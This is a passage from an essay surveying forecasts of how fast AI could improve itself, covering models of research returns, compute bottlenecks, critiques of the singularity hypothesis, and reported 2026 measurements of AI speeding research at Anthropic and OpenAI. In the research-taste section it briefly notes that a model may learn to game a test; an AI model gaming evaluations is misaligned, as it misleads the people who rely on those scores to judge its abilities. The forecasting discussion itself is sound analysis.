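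Ryan Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the new design would come first. It might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and making it as efficient as the brain would take time. Someone would run it in a huge data centre, and could probably automate much of AI research with it, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on the single gaming chip that Byrnes thinks would be enough. Greenblatt also doubted that a simple design must be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but researchers needed many years to develop them.

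Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was presumably useful by itself, and AI with only some of them might be expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Someone else answered that people who copy a finished design can add its parts in a different order. A copy of a modern steam engine may not work until the last piece is in place, even though inventors developed the design gradually from cruder engines that worked.

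Much of the disagreement was about imitation. Greenblatt expected developers to combine the new design with learning from human text, which would make it useful earlier and so spread out the transition. Byrnes answered that this would be like giving a thoughtful person a reflex to repeat whatever other people say, which would hinder understanding. Byrnes thought the combination would do no better than a language model, and that the 0 to 30 person-years begin only when the new design can do things that language models can't.

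Greenblatt also pointed out that programs took many years to cross the human range in chess and Go. Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the older Go programs, and that the new design corresponds to AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that this comparison suggests language models will automate much human work first, and that the new design will then take a year or two and vast computing power to pass the best people. A year or two is still within Byrnes's range, but the new design would arrive in a world that AI had already changed, and only organisations with enormous data centres could build it.

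## Models of AI that speeds up its own development

Converting the chess interval into computing power assumed that people would keep improving AI at the current pace. Premise 3 is most likely to fail here, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement. Good described this loop in 1965 but gave no timescale for it. Economists and forecasters have since built models that estimate how long it would take.

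### The simplest model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. If AI does all the research and nobody adds chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to A.

Let R be all the research effort so far. The remaining ingredient is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when R doubles once. If A and R both start at 1,

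A = R^r

With r = 2, doubling the total effort so far makes software four times as good. With r = 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for software to become twice as good.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, because the easy ideas go first. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

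times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, and progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling is slower.

Small differences in r add up. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good.

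| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 512 years | 1,023 years |

The first doubling would probably take much less than a year. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) expected AGI to increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when software was already doubling about once a year. If the first doubling takes a tenth of a year, every duration in the table shrinks to a tenth. Ten doublings then take about seven and a half months at r = 1.2 and two and a half years at r = 0.8. So even if each doubling takes longer than the last, AI software can improve a great deal before progress becomes slow.

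If r stays above 1, the equation gives infinitely good software in a finite time. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches whatever limits exist. The model can only describe the period before then.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If a program's efficiency doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled five times, r was 1.2. Effort is hard to measure because headcount, salaries and the computing power used for tests can grow at different rates.

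Chess has one of the better historical records for estimating r. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. If that is right, even a Stockfish that could do its own programming would have improved more and more slowly on fixed hardware. The paper's estimates for other kinds of software, such as image recognition, were mostly above 1 but had wide margins of error.

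*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 0.6 times as long. The central value is above 1, which implies that progress would accelerate, but the range includes values below 1, so the estimate doesn't settle the question.

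These estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks past efficiency gains are the wrong thing to look at. According to its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an intelligence explosion would come mainly from improvements in research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

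### When research needs experiments

The simplest model leaves out experiments. An AI researcher has to train models to test a new idea, and this takes chips that better software alone can't supply.

Economists often describe such a case with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which

effort = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

and a is between 0 and 1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this form with labour and experiment compute about equally important, so a = ½. A hundred times as much labour with the same chips then produces only ten times as much effective research.

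Cotra used it to work out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms would have to supply all the extra progress by improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times and squared it, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. After several months, the increase needed might be around tenfold.

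The need for experiments also makes acceleration harder. When software doubles and the chips stay the same, labour doubles but effective effort rises only by a factor of 1.41. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds 2, rather than 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 26 per cent longer than the one before.

But better software probably makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If each doubling of A quadrupled the value of their labour instead of doubling it, r = 1.2 would again be enough for acceleration, even with a = ½. Acceleration depends on the product of how much labour a software improvement provides, how much effective research that labour produces, and how much that research improves software.

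In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divided the loop into the same stages and considered what a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, implied for each. The assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. Davidson concluded that the first stage, from better AI to more research labour, was much stronger than expected. The evidence on the other two stages changed Davidson's view only slightly. If AI labour caused less of the speed-up than METR thought, the third stage must be stronger instead, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Davidson thought the evidence favoured accelerating progress overall, but that either outcome was still plausible.

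#### If labour cannot replace compute

In a Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. That may be too generous. Suppose researchers spend a quarter of their time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.75/k + 0.25)

which is 3.1 when k is 10 and can never exceed 4, however clever the AI becomes. Once research is close to this ceiling, effort stops growing and each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. Even at r = 1 that is twice as long. Progress can then only keep its pace if developers add chips.

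The faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against the most extreme version of this view, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds another version more plausible, in which the ceiling is several times higher than today's pace, and points out that the progress at Anthropic doesn't test it. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips could never discover them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, although it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

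People could be a bottleneck too. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI may take over every task that someone can specify clearly, while people keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He expects research to follow software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but products have reached users only moderately faster. The remaining human work would limit how much AI can speed up research, just as waiting for experiments does. This limit lasts only until AI can do that work, and the models below assume that AI will eventually do it better than people.

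### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model puts the feedback loop into a larger model of the economy. It estimates the length of a transition from a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training runs.

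Davidson built up the estimate in steps. At a steady half an order of magnitude a year, with no help from AI, the four orders take eight years. Modeling more carefully how people would increase their investment raises this to about twelve. Letting AI do part of the research, and part of the work in the rest of the economy, cuts it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median was 2.9 years.

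| Percentile of runs | Years from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 |
| 80th | 7.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 |
| 99th | 28 |

The period therefore lasted two decades in fewer than one in ten of the model's runs. Davidson's own estimates, adjusted for what the model left out, were a little more cautious, giving about a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years. Most of the period also came before AGI, since it ends when AI can do everything a human professional can.

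AI can speed up AI research considerably before it can do all of the work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of the report, Davidson estimated that automating 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8 times as fast. He estimated that increasing automation would shorten the whole period by a factor of about 2.5.

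In the same post, Davidson found it hard to get a transition of more than ten years without assuming that AGI would have taken at least 10^38 arithmetic operations to train with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times Davidson's median assumption of 10^36. Progress was already fast and would probably become faster, so if ten years of it weren't enough to take AI from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them, the last tasks would have to be far harder than the first. Davidson thought this possible, because AI might do the first fifth by relying on strengths such as memory and speed that are of little use for the rest.

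We can use the simplest model to roughly check Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. Greenblatt's figures imply that going from a strong professional to well above the best human takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a little over 15 doublings. If the first doubling takes a tenth of a year and the chips stay the same, 15 doublings take about nine months at r = 1.2, a year and a half at r = 1 and seven years at r = 0.8. Davidson's estimate therefore requires an r of about 1.1 or more, enough extra chips to make up the difference, or a first doubling that takes less than a tenth of a year.

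The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its median date for AGI was 2043, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, using newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model divides AI research into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself without them.

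If AGI means matching the best people, two milestones in the third stage correspond to the start and end of the takeoff. The first is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The second is superintelligence, which is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that the translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

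Whether the third stage accelerates depends on two opposing effects, like those that r describes. Each improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last, but AI's research taste also improves, so each experiment yields more progress. If the improvement in taste outweighs the extra effort, doublings become faster and faster even on a fixed supply of chips. Faster coding matters less and less by this point, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments it could write. Some simulations went from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stopped accelerating, and reaching superintelligence took more computing power.

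In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gave a 30 per cent chance that the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than three, leaving a 40 per cent chance that it would take longer. The model's own figures for less than one year and less than three are lower, at 26 and 43 per cent, partly because it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

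#### The update of November 2026

The group changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it. Less than three months earlier, the probability of so large a speedup by November had been under 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

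They then tried several methods of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

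Only the first of these methods includes the further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. All the forecasters concluded that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

The dates depend heavily on how fast research taste improves. In the model, it rises by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. Greenblatt estimated that the few best researchers are about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. An AI that started with the taste of a median researcher would therefore catch up with them in a year and a half at the 2025 pace, or in less than eleven months at 1.7 times that pace.

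One weakness of the method behind the February date is that the runs it keeps come from a tail of the old model's predictions. A model that assigned so low a probability to what happened may be wrong in ways that discarding the other runs can't correct. If the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates are later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He noted that small differences in acceleration can change the date greatly.

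Researchers have also disagreed about which data to use in the first stage. The original model extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of these measurements with data from inside AI companies, where the work is messier. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. The forecasters themselves, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), had already come to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of coding.

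### Judgement that is hard to check

Research taste may consist of skills that improve at different rates. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI tries out ideas in small experiments and runs the best one at full scale. The variant separates two kinds of taste. The first is knowing which small results will hold up at scale, which an AI can practise because each large run shows whether it was right. The second is knowing whether a measured improvement is worth anything, for example whether a model with a higher test score is more useful. AI gets much less practice at this because the real value is hard to measure and a model may have learned to game the test.

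The variant keeps the rate of three standard deviations a year for the first kind but uses only half a standard deviation for the second. Top-expert-dominating AI then arrives in February 2029. With three standard deviations for both, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median, which ronbodkin gives as July 2027. (The forecasters' own probabilities of 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 suggest a slightly later date.)

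Cutting the rate of improvement sixfold therefore delays the result by only 20 months. At the 2025 pace of half a standard deviation a year, closing a gap of 4.5 standard deviations would take nine years. The delay is much shorter because the other skills keep speeding up research as a whole, so judgement also improves faster each calendar year.

There is now some evidence that the two kinds of taste improve at different rates. For the checkable kind, Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models eight open research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate AI then carried out. Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing power a model's experiments needed to match a human expert's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had been doubling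 about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Sherburn found no such change in the models' final scores, which continued to double about every 14.6 months.

Greater efficiency also eases the experiment bottleneck, because it has the same effect as having more chips to run experiments on. In Cotra's version of the Cobb–Douglas function, multiplying experiment compute by 2.3 raises effective research by about half.

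AI does worse at judging research that has no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent. With so few pairs, the model's figure could be off by about ten points either way, and the researchers may themselves be wrong. Still, the contrast with Sherburn's results fits the assumption behind the later date.

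### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep accelerating its own development for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary, since most processes that accelerate at first soon slow down. Thorstad finds that supporters of the claim haven't offered strong enough evidence for it.

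Thorstad argues, among other things, that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, a self-improving AI will face harder and harder problems.

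The models already account for ideas becoming harder to find. That is why each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and whether progress accelerates depends on whether the research workforce grows faster still. The chip example suggests a high r. Density doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times over those roughly four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times. That puts r at about 5. Chips are a poor guide to AI software, since a new design has to wait for a new factory, but the example shows that ideas can become much harder to find without r falling below 1.

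Thorstad also argues that a single process that can't speed up will hold back overall progress, and that growth will run into physical limits and resource shortages. Later research on bottlenecks supports part of this, because even forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff model a shortage of chips for experiments. But such limits affect takeoff only if they set in early. Takeoff needs perhaps five or six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and software could still be far from any physical limit after supplying them.

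The argument most relevant to chess is that exponential improvements in hardware and software seem to bring only steady improvements in intelligence. Thorstad cites the steady rating gains that Thompson and colleagues found in chess and Go.

How much this matters depends on the scale. A steady rise in Elo rating, for instance, is also an exponential rise in the ratio of expected scores. Whichever scale is used, the feedback loop depends on how much useful research a better AI does, and that could grow quickly even if its score on an intelligence scale rises slowly. Thorstad's point applies to the final step, from effective compute to ability, but the estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute already allows for it. If r is above 1, each tenfold increase comes sooner than the last, so ability accelerates. If r is below 1 and the supply of chips stops growing,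 ability rises more and more slowly, as Thorstad expects.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence was reasonable in 2024, when most of the case for a feedback loop was theoretical. Companies have since measured large effects of AI on their own research. These measurements show that the loop exists, but a doubling of the research pace over one year can't show that research will keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude.

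### Which values would give decades

If hardware stayed fixed, takeoff could last decades even with r only somewhat below 1. For example, if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a tenth of a year, AI would need 27 years to complete the 15 doublings from the level of a strong professional to well above the best human. This scenario also requires chips to stop improving, but they have been getting cheaper for six decades.

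If the supply of computing power keeps growing, it sets a minimum pace. Let C be its yearly growth in orders of magnitude and S the growth of software. Research effort then grows at a rate of aS + C, because better software adds labour and new chips add both labour and experiments. In the long run software grows r times as fast as effort, so S = r(aS + C), which gives

S = rC / (1 − ar)

as long as ar is below 1. If spending on chips stays flat and they only become 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, C is about 0.18. The table shows how long it would take software and chips together to supply 4.6 orders of magnitude at these long-run rates.

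| r | Labour can fully replace compute (a = 1) | Both matter equally (a = ½) | Labour cannot replace compute (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 years | 17 years | 19 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 | Accelerates | 7 years | 12 years |

These calculations are rough and leave out the initial burst of progress when AI takes over the research. Even so, none of the values reaches 20 years. With no improvement in software, the chips alone would take 26 years. A takeoff that starts at the level of the median professional needs about 6.3 orders of magnitude. In that case, every value in the top row of the table exceeds 20 years, as does the result at the bottom end of the range that Davidson and Houlden considered for r.

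Spending makes a bigger difference than r. If investment in computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year while hardware got cheaper, chips would supply the 4.6 orders of magnitude in eight years without a feedback loop or better algorithms.

The definition of superintelligence matters about as much. In the AI Futures model, superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. If the best humans are 4.5 standard deviations above the median, an AI that starts at the median must improve by 13.5 standard deviations, which takes about 11 orders of magnitude at Greenblatt's rate. With flat spending, r = 0.8, and labour and compute equally important, this definition raises the time from 11 years to 27.

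## Evidence from AI companies on how far AI speeds up research

How fast AI can improve itself depends partly on how much it already speeds up AI research. Only the companies that build AI have the data to measure this speedup. Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the evidence.

These figures measure four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each researcher, the speed of research (how quickly a company finds better ways to build AI), and the speed of capability gains (how quickly its models improve). A large rise in one can produce only a small rise in the next. If coding takes up a third of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, they get through their work only 1.5 times as fast. Model improvement would speed up by less than that, because some of it comes from more computing power rather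 than better methods.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff did the work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

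METR measured the last of the four quantities, the speed of capability gains, using AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the old pace on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

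The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out this explanation.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

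Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. In an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this document included a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

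### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If the pace has doubled and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. AI then multiplies its progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, the same speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated. With the same 80 per cent share, METR's lower figure of 1.3 would mean a multiplier of about 1.2, and its upper figure of 3 about 2.1.

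Most of this help is AI assisting people. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life".

Capability gains have also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The likely cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can nearly double the pace of progress without any feedback loop. METR did not rely only on the AECI scores when it argued that AI is the main cause this time, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, as Cotra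 notes.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would shorten takeoff even if the pace never rose again. On Greenblatt's scale, getting from a strong professional to well above the best human takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or 4.6 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If AI developers in general progressed twice as fast, it would take 2.3 years. At 1.4 times the pace, it would take 3.3 years. But METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, and a superintelligence would also have to be good at tasks that are not well specified.

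### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure themselves

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code does not account for quality.

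Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if there is eight times as much code, and it is as good and as concise as before, then all the standard economic models imply that each researcher's output has more than doubled. In a Cobb–Douglas function where code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code gives exactly twice the output. Others at METR disagree. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs or programs that hardly anyone needed.

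Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and the median of 130 employees on research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By November staff were informally reporting about twelve times as much, according to Cotra. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the fourfold gain were literal, Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI but with technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

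Staff may overestimate AI's effect because they confuse speed with value. METR (2026) asked AI users about speed and value separately, because people who work faster may spend the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, Anthropic reports that in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that prevented a type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. Presumably Anthropic would never have paid anyone to spend four years on this, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

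Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February, Anthropic used one as evidence that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and concluded that it provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse and the framing was poor.

Controlled experiments should be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare software developers' work with and without AI, some developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so such an experiment is likely to underestimate its effect.

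In September, Anthropic published a different kind of measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One chart divides the company's AI research and development by how far AI has automated it. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work (Campbell, 2026). None of the work was at Level 5, the highest level. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures from within the company.

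OpenAI found that by mid-August its research organisation's AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as agents doing three days' work for each day a researcher works. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected that the figure measures running time, not results. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a whole workday to the total.

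The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. But according to the journalist Long Yue's Chinese-language summary of the figures, OpenAI warned that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not be the only cause. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on or when to stop, made up only a small part of the agents' output. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

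OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described a "jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Evidently, an agent can still need help with a task of a few hours even if it can do days of work under direction.

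Apart from METR's assessment, all these figures come from companies reporting on themselves. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic published it days after filing to go public, which gave the company a reason to present its progress as fast.

The estimates for Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to what matters for takeoff:

| Quantity | Estimate for Anthropic | Where it comes from |
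|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI writes | Over 80 per cent (May 2026) | Company records |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level (spring 2026) | Company records |
| Output per researcher | 4 times (March), about 12 times (November) | Staff's own estimates |
| Speed of research | 2 to 3 times | Cotra's calculation from METR's result |
| Speed of capability gains | About 2 times (October 2026) | METR's assessment |

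### Direct tests of research ability

In tests of AI as a researcher, it does best when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can score the result. This helps explain why AI speeds up people's work so much yet leads so little of the research by itself. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

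AI can also carry out a whole project if people choose the problem. In an Anthropic experiment published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, and because each attempt got a score, they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is an important part of research, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

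AI does much worse when it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In the TASTE test of Baig and colleagues, the best model did little better than guessing when it compared safety proposals. Anthropic found more encouraging results for smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 gave the better answer 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the improvement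 between models is more informative than their win over people.

### Two sceptical readings

Arvind Narayanan wrote about Anthropic's automation chart in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. He argued that people were conflating five things, each of which could happen without the next: giving AI a task, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, and recursive self-improvement. He thought even Level 5 seemed to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, which is far short of AI building its own successor.

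METR's assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, so the claim of faster progress no longer has to rest on how many tasks AI does. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is now good at this kind of work. If so, AI would speed up progress a great deal even if people kept choosing the research directions. But neither METR's measurement nor Anthropic's argument shows that AI research can run without people.

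Narayanan's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas. True progress also becomes clear only in retrospect, so people pursue what they can measure in the meantime. AECI could have this problem too. A company that uses AI to raise test scores may raise them twice as fast without its models becoming useful twice as fast. Lorica also notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

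Ramez Naam objects that the tasks AI can do in real work are much shorter than forecasts suggested. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times what OpenAI measured internally, and Naam put the ratio at 111 for the original *AI 2027* scenario.

If the gap between the benchmark and real work stayed constant, AGI and superintelligence would both arrive later, but the time between them would not change. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can reliably do has been doubling roughly every four months, so real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. However, Naam found that the gap is growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could do in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, takeoff itself will take longer, but four months of data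 from one company is too little to establish a trend.

Naam's figures are also compatible with METR's. An agent that can reliably do only short tasks can still save researchers a great deal of time if they check its work and give it the next task. Both sets of figures fit a company where AI is a very fast assistant and people still coordinate the project. They differ mainly in what they imply about how soon that will change.

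### What would show the loop closing

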